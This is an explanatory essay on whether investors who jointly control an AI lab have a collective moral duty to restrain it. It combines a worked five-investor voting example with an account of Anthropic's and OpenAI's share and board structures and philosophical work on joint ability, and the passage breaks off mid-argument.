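# Collective duties of investors who control an AI lab together but not individually

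## Control that several investors hold together and none holds alone

Joint control is the power of several investors to decide a matter together when none of them can decide it alone. It can arise in any company with a handful of large owners. AI labs, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, have good reason to take money from more than one investor. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the lab Anthropic, put the cost of training a model at close to $1 billion in April 2024 and expected $5 billion to $10 billion for 2025 and 2026, according to a January 2025 staff report from the US competition regulator, the FTC. Investors who supply such sums usually acquire some power over the lab in return. Investors with joint control may be able to impose restraint, which means making the lab delay, limit or drop a dangerous activity. The simplest example is postponing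 the release of a new model. If they could do this together, are they morally required to join forces, and who is to blame if none of them tries?

### What an investor receives

Investors normally buy shares, which are units of ownership that entitle their holders to part of the company's profits or sale price and, in most cases, to a vote. Anthropic, like many American companies, is incorporated in Delaware. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, each share carries one vote unless the certificate of incorporation, the company's founding document, provides otherwise. Anthropic has used that exception. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, describes one class of shares with one vote each and another class, held mostly by strategic business partners, with no votes except where the law requires them. An investor's share of the profits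 can therefore be much larger than its share of the votes.

Even shareholders with full voting rights seldom vote on decisions such as whether to release a model. Under the Delaware Code, the board of directors manages the company's business unless the law or the company's certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. *The Delaware Way*, the state's official guide to this rule, lists long-term business plans and the hiring and firing of executives among the board's tasks, and adds that some major transactions also need shareholders' consent. Shareholders mainly elect the directors, though they may also vote on significant matters of policy and governance, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Spotlight on Proxy Matters*.

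A large investor may therefore want a board seat. The director who fills it has one vote among several and owes duties of loyalty and care to the company and its stockholders, so the investor cannot simply dictate how that director votes. An observer seat gives an investor less influence because an observer can attend meetings but cannot vote. Microsoft gave up its observer seat at OpenAI in 2024.

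Investors can also bargain for rights by contract. The Delaware Code lets a corporation promise its stockholders that it will not take certain actions, or will take them only with the consent of named persons, as long as the promise does not conflict with its certificate of incorporation. An investor whose consent is required has a veto. Most of the contract rights that FTC staff found in Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and in Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, were weaker than a veto. At least one partnership allowed the investor's executives to consult with or advise the lab. In at least one, the lab could not release a new model on its own before launching it on the investor's cloud service. That clause served commercial parity and does not in itself give the investor a right to halt a release. The labs had also committed to spending billions of dollars on their investors'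 cloud services, which made them dependent on those investors in a way that voting power does not measure.

A voting threshold is the number of votes a proposal needs to pass. Delaware companies may set their own thresholds within limits. If they set none, a majority of the voting shares must be present at a meeting, in person or by proxy, and an ordinary proposal passes with a majority of the shares present. Little more than a quarter of all the shares can be enough, because absent shares are not counted. When the threshold is a fraction of all the votes in existence, staying away has the same effect as voting no. Control is joint when no single investor has enough votes to reach the threshold but several together do.

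### The five-investor case

Suppose a lab has five investors, A, B, C, D and E, who hold 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 votes, 100 in all. The lab is about to release a model that carries a serious risk of grave harm to people outside the company. Postponing the release would remove most of that risk, and the lab has agreed by contract to postpone if the investors pass a resolution to do so with at least 60 votes. All five know of the risk, and they have made no agreement about how to vote. A delay would cost each of them some income but would not endanger its business. The risk and the effect of postponing are assumptions, not claims about an existing lab.

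No investor can pass the resolution alone, since the largest has 30 votes. No pair can either, because A and B, the two largest, have 55 between them. Six of the ten possible trios can pass it. For example, A, C and E have exactly 60 votes, as do B, C and D, but A, D and E fall short with 55.

No single investor has a veto, because the other four have 70 votes if A refuses and more if anyone else does. But if A and one of B, C or D refuse, or if B and C both refuse, the other three cannot reach 60.

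An investor is decisive when its vote changes the result, given how the others vote. Each of the other four may support the resolution or not, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. The table gives the number of combinations in which each investor is decisive.

| Investor | Votes | Decisive when the others' votes in favour total | Decisive in how many of 16 combinations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
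| A | 30 | 30 to 59 | 8 | 50% |
| B | 25 | 35 to 59 | 6 | 37.5% |
| C | 20 | 40 to 59 | 6 | 37.5% |
| D | 15 | 45 to 59 | 4 | 25% |
| E | 10 | 50 to 59 | 2 | 12.5% |

D's row works as follows. D's 15 votes change the result only if the others have at least 45 votes in favour (because 45 + 15 = 60) and fewer than 60 (because otherwise the resolution passes without D). Four combinations of the others fall in that range: A and B with 55, A and C with 50, B and C with 45, and B, C and E with 55. In the remaining twelve, D's vote makes no difference because the others either have too few votes, as A and E do with 40, or already have enough, as A, C and E do with 60.

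B has five more votes than C but is decisive exactly as often, because the extra five don't matter in any combination. The economist Dennis Leech (2002) points out in *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices* that a member's number of votes bears little relation to their voting power, which depends on how all the other votes are distributed. The Banzhaf index, one of two classic measures of voting power, is based on a count of the cases in which one member's vote changes the outcome, which Leech calls swings. The other measure, the Shapley-Shubik index, comes from a model in which the winners bargain over how to divide a prize. Leech computed both for shareholders in a large sample of British companies and found that the Banzhaf index fitted much better with what experts and case studies indicated about who controlled such firms. It also suits the present case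 for a more basic reason, which is that the investors who vote for a postponement can't divide it among themselves like a prize.

The percentages treat all 16 combinations as equally likely, but real investors do not vote at random. Leech warns that an index of this sort cannot predict any particular vote. If all five investors want an early return on their money, the most likely combination is the one in which nobody else supports the resolution, and in that combination even A is not decisive.

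### Groups that can act and groups that cannot

The lab in this example is a group agent, meaning a group that has its own procedure for making decisions and can act and be held to account as one body. The philosopher Peter French calls such groups conglomerates and contrasts them with aggregates, which are loose collections of people such as the crowd that forms at a car accident. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* describes two relevant differences. A conglomerate keeps its identity when its members change, so if C sold its shares to a newcomer, the lab would still be the same company, bound by the same promises. French also holds that blame for what a conglomerate does falls on the group as a whole, while blame ascribed to an aggregate falls on its members as individuals.

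Considered apart from the lab, the five investors resemble the crowd more than the company. They do have a voting rule, but it is part of the lab's arrangements and turns votes into a decision that binds the lab. It gives the five no way to settle beforehand what they want or to hold one another to a promise of support. In that sense they are an unstructured group, a set of people or firms with no shared procedure for making decisions. A critic could object that shareholders who vote are already acting as a body, and the Delaware Code does describe a sufficient vote as "the act of the stockholders". This objection has some force once the votes are in, but less before anyone has proposed a resolution, which is when a duty to coordinate would have to apply.

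The five investors are only separate firms until they set up a way to make decisions together, but they are not far from doing so. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Larry May uses the term "putative group" for an aggregate with enough potential leadership and solidarity to set up a decision procedure. Investors in one company could set one up with a written contract. For instance, Delaware law allows them to transfer their shares to a trustee, who then votes them all.

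Duties divide in a similar way. If each of the five investors owes the lab a payment on Friday, there are five duties, and each investor can discharge its own whatever the others do. A duty to secure the postponement is different, because nobody can owe what it has no power to deliver, and no investor can deliver 60 votes. If there is such a duty, it must be a collective duty, one that falls on several agents together and is not just a list of separate duties. Each investor may also have duties of its own, to vote in favour or to approach the others, which it can fulfil alone.

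Nearly all philosophers accept that a group can be responsible if this means only that its members are, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005). They disagree about whether a group can bear responsibility that goes beyond its members' contributions. Sceptics such as Jan Narveson hold that only individuals can bear moral responsibility in the full sense, because only individuals are moral agents. French replies that some things are true only of groups, since no single person can disband or pass an amendment. Likewise, no investor in the five-investor case can pass the resolution alone. But this does not settle whether the five together, each of them, or nobody is at fault when it does not pass.

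### The argument for a duty to coordinate

The case for holding the investors to account has four premises.

1. The investors together can restrain the lab at moderate cost.
2. Those who together can prevent grave harm at moderate cost ought together to do so, even if they are unorganised.
3. When a group ought to act, each member ought to take the steps open to it.
4. Whoever fails to do so without excuse shares the blame.

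The first two premises imply that the five investors together ought to postpone the release. The third implies that this duty places a demand on each investor individually. The fourth implies that an investor that ignores the demand without an excuse is partly to blame for the harm.

Premise 1 is a factual claim, and the other three are moral claims. Premise 1 holds on paper in the invented case, but for a real lab it depends on who holds which votes. Premise 2 is contentious because it places a duty on a set of agents that cannot deliberate or decide as a set. Virginia Held, however, argued in 1970 that even a random collection of people can be to blame for failing to organise. Premise 3 is vague about the steps it requires, which might be only a vote in favour or might include weeks of persuading the others. Premise 4 does not specify which excuses count, and a generous list would leave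 the premise with no force.

The argument also depends on what "can" means in premise 1. It might mean only that the investors hold enough votes between them, which is easy to check and true of the five. It might instead mean that they are able to find one another, agree and vote together, which is harder to establish. Premise 2 is more plausible the more "can" includes, since it would be harsh to demand something of people that they could do only by luck. If premise 1 is true only in the first sense and premise 2 only in the second, the conclusion does not follow.

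### Five true pleas

Suppose none of the five acts, the lab releases the model, and grave harm results. A can point out that it had 30 votes and the resolution to postpone needed 60, so its support alone would have left the resolution 30 votes short. E's support alone would have left it 50 short, and B, C and D can each give a similar figure. They are all right, because given what the others did, no investor could have stopped the lab with its vote.

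The pleas are nonetheless hard to accept together. If A's plea is a full excuse, so are the other four, since they rest on the same kind of fact. Then nobody is to blame for a harm that five well-informed firms could together have prevented at moderate cost. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a bad outcome of human choices that seems to be no individual's fault. Blaming the group instead does little to solve the problem, because the five investors are not a company that someone could sue or reform.

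The plea also depends, awkwardly, on what the other investors did. If A and B had voted in favour, making 55 votes, and C, D and E had not, any one of those three could have carried the resolution, so none of them could truthfully plead that its vote would have made no difference. If A and B had not voted in favour either, all five could make that plea. Each investor's defence therefore becomes stronger as more of them fail to act, and each one's inaction helps give the others their defence.

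Moreover, the plea covers only one vote, with the other four held fixed. A could also have written to B and C before the release, offered to vote for a postponement if they did too, and asked for an answer. Together, the three had 75 votes. It is uncertain whether such a letter would have changed anything, but the vote count does not show that it would have been useless.

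## Who can outvote whom at Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs

In the five-investor case, 60 votes are enough under the contract to force a postponement. Real labs have more complicated arrangements. Whether premise 1 holds for a particular lab depends on which powers its outside investors have and how many of them must act together to use those powers.

Investors can have four kinds of power over a lab. They can elect directors. They can veto a proposal as a class when the law or the certificate of incorporation requires separate consent from the holders of one type of share. They can hold contract rights over money or computing capacity that the lab needs. They can also refuse to invest in the next funding round, which requires neither a vote nor a contract. Each of these powers amounts to joint control if it is effective only when several investors use it together.

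### Anthropic before its listing

Anthropic was a private company until November 2026, when it went public on the Nasdaq exchange. Its board had seven seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), uses the certificate of incorporation to identify who filled them. Holders of common stock elected two directors, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. Holders of voting preferred stock, the type start-up investors usually buy, elected Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the venture capital firm Spark Capital. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elected the other four. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as five people with no financial interest in the company, whose power to choose directors would grow to cover a majority of the board.

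The preferred investors therefore jointly controlled one seat in seven. That seat could have decided a vote in the autumn of 2026, when one of the Trust's four seats was empty and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break ties. Suppose the Trust's three sitting directors had wanted to postpone a release and both Amodeis had opposed the postponement. With Razavi's support, it would have passed by four votes to two. If Razavi had voted against it, the vote would have been tied at three, and Dario Amodei could have used his tie-breaking vote to defeat it.

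An older version of the certificate gave the preferred investors' director somewhat more weight. For certain matters, listed in an unpublished agreement, the company needed approval from either that director or 61% of the board (five of seven directors). Five other directors could therefore go ahead without her, so she had no veto. By October 2026 the certificate no longer contained the rule, though loops thinks another unpublished contract with investors probably gives her some powers.

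The stockholders' most important joint power was to change or end the Trust. Anthropic's outside lawyers explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a supermajority of stockholders could change the arrangement, and that the required fraction would grow as the company's technology became more powerful. Fortune reported in June 2026 that a supermajority of investors could end the Trust. Fried and Reiter, whose paper the article discusses, count this power in Anthropic's favour. The post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had never shown that the Trust could do anything the stockholders disliked.

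The certificate is consistent with all this because it protects the Trust's stock but does not determine who controls the Trust. The Trust owns a special class of stock, Class T, which carries its right to elect directors. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a commentary on an earlier version, concluded that this stock would last until the Trust chose to convert it, and that Anthropic could not take away the Trust's powers in the meantime. According to loops, conversion under the September 2026 version requires both the Trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes of shares. A separate trust agreement governs who controls the Trust, and loops presumes that it contains the stockholders' override. The Swiss magazine Bilanz, in *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), reported on October 22 that Anthropic had still not disclosed the terms governing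 the Trust.

Even if the threshold were published, it would not show which investors could have ended the Trust together, because that also depends on how the votes were distributed, as in the five-investor case. Founders and employees held some of the votes. Stockholders fairly clearly had an override, but it is much less clear that outside investors could have used it on their own.

### The founders' share

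The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve a special class of shares giving the seven co-founders collective voting control in most corporate matters. The Delaware Code requires a stockholder vote for such a change to a company's certificate, and the new class now exists, so the stockholders must have approved it. The approval does not show how the outside investors voted, or whether they had enough votes to defeat the proposal against the founders and employees. If they did, they gave up most of their joint control by letting the proposal pass.

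Anthropic had five classes of stock after its listing. The table combines descriptions of them from Anthropic's S-1 and from *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

| Class | Who holds it | Votes on general matters | Directors | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and others | 49.9% between them | Vote on three of seven | Yes |
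| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% | Votes on three of seven | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | None | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects four of seven | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters only | See below | No |

On an ordinary resolution, the single Class F share outvotes all the Class A shares together. In the terms of the five-investor case, its holder is the only decisive shareholder in every combination. According to the S-1, buyers of Class A stock "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to stockholders. Selling more Class A shares does not dilute the founders' 50.1%. The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, so they hold part of the remaining 49.9%.

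Amazon and Google have no general votes at Anthropic. After the listing, Amazon held 14.6% of the company's stock and Google 13.4%, both in Class N shares (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). These shares gain votes only if Amazon or Google sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, at which point they generally become Class A shares with one vote each.

The other shareholders could outvote the co-founders only if the co-founders deadlock. A majority of the co-founders decides how to cast the Class F votes, but if no majority can agree, those votes follow the same proportions as the Class A votes. If 70% of the Class A votes favour a resolution, then 70% of the Class F votes do too, and it passes. The Class A shareholders then jointly decide the outcome, though the founders' own Class A shares still count. Such a deadlock is improbable. There are seven co-founders, so they could split evenly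 on a yes-or-no question only if at least one abstained or left. An election with three or more candidates could divide them more easily.

The Class F share also ends if fewer than three of the seven founders remain in their joint company for 90 days. Founders can lose their place by quitting, dying or selling too many shares, according to a Reuters story republished in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026). Once the share ends, only Class A holders would have the general vote. But the board would divide into three groups whose members serve three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Shareholders could then fill only a fraction of their seats each year, and the Trust would still elect the majority of the board.

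### Who can overrule the Trust after the listing

The directors chosen by the Trust hold four of the seven board seats, enough to carry a vote, so they could in principle postpone a release over the objections of the other three. They have legal room to do so because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of other people it affects and a stated public purpose. The Trust itself cannot order a postponement, since the S-1 denies it any authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Its trustees choose directors and give advice. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, said he had not seen any explicit rule reserving decisions about postponing releases for the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

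The other parties have at least one check on the Trust. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), one of the Trust's four directors holds a designated seat. When the Trust fills that seat, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and send it to a vote of the employees. KSL reports that Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires such a committee to consist of independent directors, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls, and Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust's power over the board. If the designated seat went to a director who disagreed with the Trust, the Trust would have three reliable votes out of seven.

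There also seems to be a broader override. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the preliminary prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If he is right, they can do so without outside investors. His conclusion does not settle whether the older override by a supermajority of stockholders also survived the listing. Even if it did, it may be of little use to outside investors. If it requires two thirds of the votes on general matters, nobody could reach that threshold without the founders, because all the Class A shares together carry 49.9%. Outside investors could end the Trust by themselves only if the rule left out the Class F share or counted each class separately.

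### OpenAI, SpaceX and Meta

OpenAI gives its outside investors even less say over the board. It turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. Stokel-Walker reports that the non-profit OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of the shares but can appoint and remove every director. The holders of the other 74% could not elect a single director even if they all agreed. Microsoft put its own stake at about 27% at the time of the conversion, slightly more than the Foundation's, though any later issue of shares would have diluted it. The gap between ownership and control is therefore as wide at OpenAI as at Anthropic, but at OpenAI a non-profit holds control rather than a set of founders.

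Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Normally, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designee decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, questions how independent the Foundation will be in practice, because many of its directors also sit on the company's board.

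Under Delaware law, OpenAI's other stockholders would ordinarily still vote on mergers, the sale of substantially all of the company's assets and changes to its certificate of incorporation. Investors can also have influence without votes, as they did when they pressed for Altman's return in November 2023.

At SpaceX, which owns the lab xAI, the recent listing concentrated power in the hands of its chief executive, Elon Musk, according to the Reuters story in Ya Libnan. Meta, which develops its models in-house, has long had a similar structure, with Mark Zuckerberg holding most of the votes. Shareholder activists, who could not outvote him, raised children's safety at Meta's annual meetings for years while the company resisted them. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns on that subject, and the activists may have been right about the risk.

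These companies are not unusual. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Among all new listings, the proportion was 41%, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

In the five-investor case, the investors can pass a binding resolution if enough of them agree. Outside investors in Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX or Meta would ordinarily lose such a vote, or not have one, however well they coordinated, so the argument is harder to make about them in this respect. If premise 1 is true of them, it must be because of some other power they have.

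### Class vetoes

Delaware law gives even Class N holders a vote on some matters. A change to the certificate that would worsen a class's special rights needs approval from a majority of that class, voting separately. Class N includes the stakes of Amazon and Google, and a block of about 5% of Anthropic's stock that the company placed in its Public Benefit Fund.

If these three holdings made up the whole class, they would total about 33% of the company, so a majority of the class would be just over 16.5%. Neither Amazon, with 14.6%, nor Google, with 13.4%, could block a change alone, but the two could together. They could still do so if the class had other members, as long as all the other holders combined had no more shares than the two of them. The calculation assumes that the fund can vote its shares.

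Amazon and Google, two of the largest companies in the world, have joint control in the same sense as in the five-investor case, but it gives them little power to restrain the lab. Their veto protects the rights attached to Class N shares, such as the claim on profits, and a model release does not affect those rights. They could perhaps withhold consent to an unrelated change until Anthropic agreed to delay a release, but only if Anthropic needed their consent to that change.

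### Money and computing

Contract rights affect a lab's daily operations more than voting rights do. Alongside its public offering, Anthropic sold $26 billion of Class N stock to Google, NVIDIA, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Five of the seven already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. According to Zinner, suppliers' contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on promised financing, which deliveries trigger payments and what happens if rent goes unpaid. He adds that these rights do not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the lab.

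The financing rights became less important when Anthropic listed. Google had offered Anthropic another $20 billion subject to conditions, but it bought $10 billion of stock, which halved the amount still on offer. AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic received and deployed AMD's chips, and it paid half of that at once. Up to $12.5 billion from the two companies is still conditional. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the whole sale, so it could probably do without the conditional money for some time.

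Computing capacity is harder to replace. Anthropic has committed roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. If one supplier withdrew, the lab might be able to turn to the others, but if several withdrew together, it might not have enough capacity to train or run a new model. A supplier that has promised capacity, however, cannot withhold it just because it dislikes a planned release. It would need a contract term that allowed it to refuse, or it would have to wait until the contract came up for renewal.

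This power also comes from being a supplier and has little to do with owning shares. Broadcom was supplying Anthropic with equipment, and had offered to finance some of the payments for it, before buying about $1 billion of Anthropic stock in November. Broadcom could have slowed Anthropic down before the purchase in largely the same ways as after it. An argument about investors' duties therefore applies to some companies because of what they sell, and would apply equally to a supplier with no shares.

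### The next funding round

An investor can refuse to provide new money without anyone's permission, but its refusal restrains the lab only if others refuse too. If the lab in the five-investor case needed $60 billion to finish training its next model, and each investor could provide $1 billion for every vote it holds, no single refusal would leave the lab short. If A and B both refused, however, the lab could raise at most $45 billion. Any other pair that could defeat the resolution to postpone could also stop the funding round, because the resolution needed 60 votes and the round needs $60 billion.

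The list of investors in a funding round is not fixed. If five investors refuse to fund a lab, a sixth might step in, perhaps at a lower price, and the five would lose their place in the round without slowing the lab. A listed company can also sell shares to the public. Anthropic raised about $81 billion in its public offering before the underwriters bought any extra shares, and no small group of firms could have stopped thousands of other buyers from taking part.

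Anthropic also does not need a new funding round soon. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion before the listing, and the expected proceeds would bring that to roughly $248 billion. That is more than three times the $70.7 billion of contractual commitments due in the twelve months after September 2026. Anthropic has other costs, but it also has revenue, and Mowshowitz describes it as profitable. Investors' refusal to provide money could matter again later, given the $900 billion Anthropic has promised to spend. For now, this form of joint power is more plausible at a private lab that has little cash and depends on a few large backers.

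Withholding money is also an imprecise way to restrain a lab, because investors who refuse a funding round do not choose which project the lab cuts. The lab might drop the dangerous model, or it might cut safety research instead because the model is expected to bring in the most revenue. Offering the money on condition that the lab postpones the model's release would restrain it more directly, but the investors would have to agree on the same condition and keep to it.

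### Power to remove a safeguard

Before the listing, the clearest joint power Anthropic's stockholders held over the lab's governance was their override, which let them change or end the Trust, the body that chose a growing number of the directors. The override did not let them postpone anything. Investors who considered the Trust too lax could have tried to replace it with something stricter, and those who feared it would delay a profitable model could have used the same votes to get rid of it.

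Suppose the lab in the five-investor case has a trust of this kind, and that ending it takes 75 of the 100 votes. A, B and C together have exactly 75, so they could end it. A alone could block this, since the other four have only 70. If A wanted to end the trust, any two of B, C, D and E could block it by refusing, except D and E, whose refusal would leave the others with 75. For example, the remaining three would have 55 votes if B and C refused, and 70 if C and E refused. Passing the resolution to postpone took at least three investors, but one or two can preserve the trust by withholding their votes.

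A high threshold therefore makes restraint easier when a safeguard already exists and investors might remove it. Anthropic planned to raise the required supermajority over time, which would make removal harder. An investor that votes to end a useful safeguard contributes to the harm by its own act, so the familiar duty not to help cause harm applies, without any appeal to what an unorganised group owes. Premise 2 matters instead when doing nothing would let the harm happen, such as when nobody refuses a funding round or proposes a resolution.

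Organising investors also carries a risk. If A, B and C set up a way to vote together so that they could postpone a dangerous release, they would also have the 75 votes needed to end the trust the next time it limited their profits.

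## Joint ability: whether investors are able to act together

A group has the joint ability to do something if some combination of actions open to its members would bring it about. Premise 1 is that investors have the joint ability to restrain a lab at moderate cost. A lab's voting rules show whether some combination of the investors' votes would win, but not whether the investors could carry it out or at what cost.

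Whether investors can act together matters because of the principle that "ought" implies "can", which means that nobody has a duty to do something unless they have both the ability and the opportunity to do it. In *Joint Abilities* (2025), the philosopher Maike Albertzart describes this principle as widely accepted. Philosophers disagree about what a group needs in order to have a joint ability.

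### Enough votes between them

The philosopher Stephanie Collins gives one of the less demanding definitions in *Abilities and Obligations*. An unorganised group can produce an outcome if each member can do their part in a pattern of actions that would robustly secure it. The members need not have a plan or even know that they are contributing. By this test the five investors can postpone the release, because each can vote in favour and 12 of the 32 possible combinations of votes reach 60: six trios, all five groups of four, and the full five.

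The word "robustly" excludes lucky results. Collins imagines fifty philosophers playing darts at a conference. They are not able to hit a bull's eye each on the same evening, even if by some fluke they all do. The investors are better placed, because once A, B and C have voted in favour, the result no longer depends on luck. Collins also treats ability as a matter of degree. If the resolution needed 60 votes, the investors could lose any one supporter and still pass it. If it needed 95, a single refusal would defeat it, so by her account they would be less able to postpone the release.

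Albertzart thinks this definition is too loose. If enough unskilled players throw darts, one of them will almost certainly hit the bull's eye, but she denies that the crowd is able to hit it, because an ability is something its holder can choose to use. Similarly, if each of the five investors voted by tossing a coin, the resolution would pass 37.5% of the time, but this wouldn't be evidence that they could work together. Albertzart therefore restricts joint ability to joint actions, in which the participants share a goal and respond to one another's intentions.

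The philosopher Anne Schwenkenbecher takes a position between these two. In a definition that Albertzart quotes, two agents are jointly able to do something if each can do its part, the parts are compatible, and the agents are "in principle capable of intentionally combining them". The five investors pass this test too, but a group can pass it and still face many obstacles in practice. In her earlier *The limits of joint duties* (2014), Schwenkenbecher concluded that members of random groups rarely acquire duties to act together.

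### Pinkert's conditions

Felix Pinkert asked in 2014 when a loose collection of people can have an obligation together, and he proposed stricter conditions. He built on Virginia Held's work on random collections of individuals and distinguished what a group can do immediately from what it can do after some preparation.

A group is immediately able to do something if exactly one pattern of actions that would achieve the result stands out to the members, and each relevant member believes that the group needs her part in that pattern. A few bystanders who see a man trapped under a fallen beam would normally have this ability, since lifting the beam together is the obvious plan and each can see that the others are not strong enough without her.

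A group that fails these conditions may still be able to act later. It has this mediated ability if it can immediately perform some other joint action that would put it in a position to do what is required. The relevant members must also believe that this first step would have that effect and that they would have to take it. Several such steps can form a chain. Wringe (2018) points out in *Global Obligations, Collective Capacities, and 'Ought Implies Can'* that the definition lets a group have abilities without being a group agent.

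Taken literally, the conditions for immediate ability seem to imply that a higher threshold can make the five investors more able to reach it, which is hard to accept. The most obvious pattern is for all five to vote in favour, but no investor has a veto, so none can correctly believe that the resolution needs its vote. In a trio, each investor could correctly believe this. No pair has 60 votes, so if A, C and E are the only supporters, the resolution needs all three. But six different trios can pass the resolution, and nothing singles out one of them, so the investors seem to lack immediate ability. If the threshold were 95, they would have it, because the resolution would need all five votes.

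Collins makes a related objection. Many outcomes can come about in several ways, and she finds it strange that a group should lose an ability because there is more than one way to use it.

Mediated ability removes much of the difficulty. Suppose A writes to B and C six weeks before the release and proposes that the three of them vote to postpone it. If B and C accept, it is clear which three investors will act, and each knows that the other two cannot succeed without its vote unless D or E joins. The investors were therefore able to postpone the release even before A wrote, provided they believed that such a letter could lead to an agreement. On the day before the release, there may be no time for a reply, and the same five investors, with the same votes, may no longer be able to postpone it. Anyone who claims that investors "could have" restrained a lab therefore needs to specify when they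 could have done so.

### Beliefs and excuses

Pinkert's conditions about belief are more troublesome. Wringe imagines rescuers who save a whole drowning crew one person at a time. At the start none of them believes they can save everyone, and at each stage they can see only how to reach the next swimmer. If similar rescuers would succeed in similar circumstances, their success is not luck, and they seem to have had the ability from the beginning. In a variant, they only hope to succeed and never believe that they will.

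Wringe also argues that the belief conditions would make it too easy to escape an obligation. If a group cannot act unless its members believe in the plan, one member can free the whole group from its duty by discouraging the others. In the five-investor case, B could tell everyone that investors never agree on anything and that writing letters is a waste of time. If the others believed B, the five would lose their joint ability and, with it, any duty to postpone the release. Wringe anticipates the reply that B would be wrong to discourage the others. He answers that a serious obligation should not be so easy to escape, even if escaping it requires doing something wrong.

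His comparison with individuals suggests a way to fix this. Suppose a father has promised to bring his son a present from a trip, but it doesn't occur to him that he has a free half-day for shopping. He is still able to buy the present, because he should have thought of using that time. The same standard suits large investors, who employ people to study the companies they own. Their ability to act together depends on what they could have learned and worked out with reasonable effort, rather than on what they happened to believe.

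With this repair, investors are jointly able to restrain a lab, in the sense that a duty requires, if each can find out enough about the others' holdings and intentions, they can settle on one plan in the time available, and they are likely to succeed if they try. The last condition comes from the philosopher Holly Lawford-Smith, although she uses it to argue that only agents can have duties.

The five investors probably meet all three conditions. They know the risk and one another's holdings, the contract already specifies the resolution, and the lab has promised to obey it. Real investors may find the second condition hardest to meet. Those who worry about a model might disagree on whether to seek a three-month delay, an outside test, a limited release or a new director, and if they split their support among these plans, none may get enough votes.

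### Unwillingness and distrust

The condition "likely to succeed if they try" does not settle whether a group is able to act when its members would not try. Lawford-Smith argues, for example, that German soldiers in 1940 could not have launched a coup against Hitler because they had good reason to distrust one another. Wringe replies that if each had tried in the right way, they would have stopped him, so there is a sense in which they could have. He adds that other facts, such as fear and the danger of betrayal, may explain why they had no obligation to stop him.

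Investors face nothing like a soldier's danger, but the example separates two obstacles: a willing member cannot rely on the others, or the members do not want the result enough to make the sacrifices it requires. Collins thinks it is politically important not to confuse inability with a lack of will, since otherwise people could excuse themselves from anything by not wanting to do it. For Albertzart, however, an agent's ability to do something with particular partners depends partly on whether those partners are willing.

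Both positions are plausible if they answer different questions. If B and C refuse to postpone the release, A cannot postpone it with them, and their refusal may well excuse A. But it does not follow that the five together were unable to postpone it. B and C cannot claim that their own unwillingness made postponement impossible.

### Two coordination problems

Two small games show how these obstacles differ. Suppose A has promised its 30 votes to the postponement, and D and E will vote against. B's support alone would bring the total to 55, and C's alone would bring it to 50, so the resolution passes only if both support it. Postponement is worth $6 million each to B and C, after subtracting the income they lose through the delay, because a disaster would damage their investment. Supporting the resolution costs each of them $4 million in legal fees, staff time and lost goodwill with the lab's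 management. Each cell of the table shows B's net gain, then C's, in millions of dollars.

| | C supports | C refuses |
|---|---|---|
| B supports | 2, 2 | −4, 0 |
| B refuses | 0, −4 | 0, 0 |

B does best to support the resolution if it expects C to support it, since 2 is more than 0, and to refuse if it expects C to refuse. Game theorists call this an assurance game. If *p* is the probability that C supports the resolution, B's expected gain from supporting it is 6*p* − 4, which is positive only if *p* is greater than two thirds. Two investors who both want the postponement could therefore each refuse because they are only 60% sure that the other will support it. A credible promise of support would solve the problem, as would a pledge to vote in favour only if the other does.

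Now suppose B and C will both vote in favour at no cost, which gives 45 votes, and A is undecided. D and E still oppose the postponement. B and C can each spend $4 million on research and meetings to win A over. If only one does, there is an even chance that A agrees, and if both do, A certainly agrees. Postponement is again worth $6 million to each. An investor that pays alone therefore has an expected benefit of $3 million and a net loss of $1 million, while the other expects to gain $3 million without paying anything.

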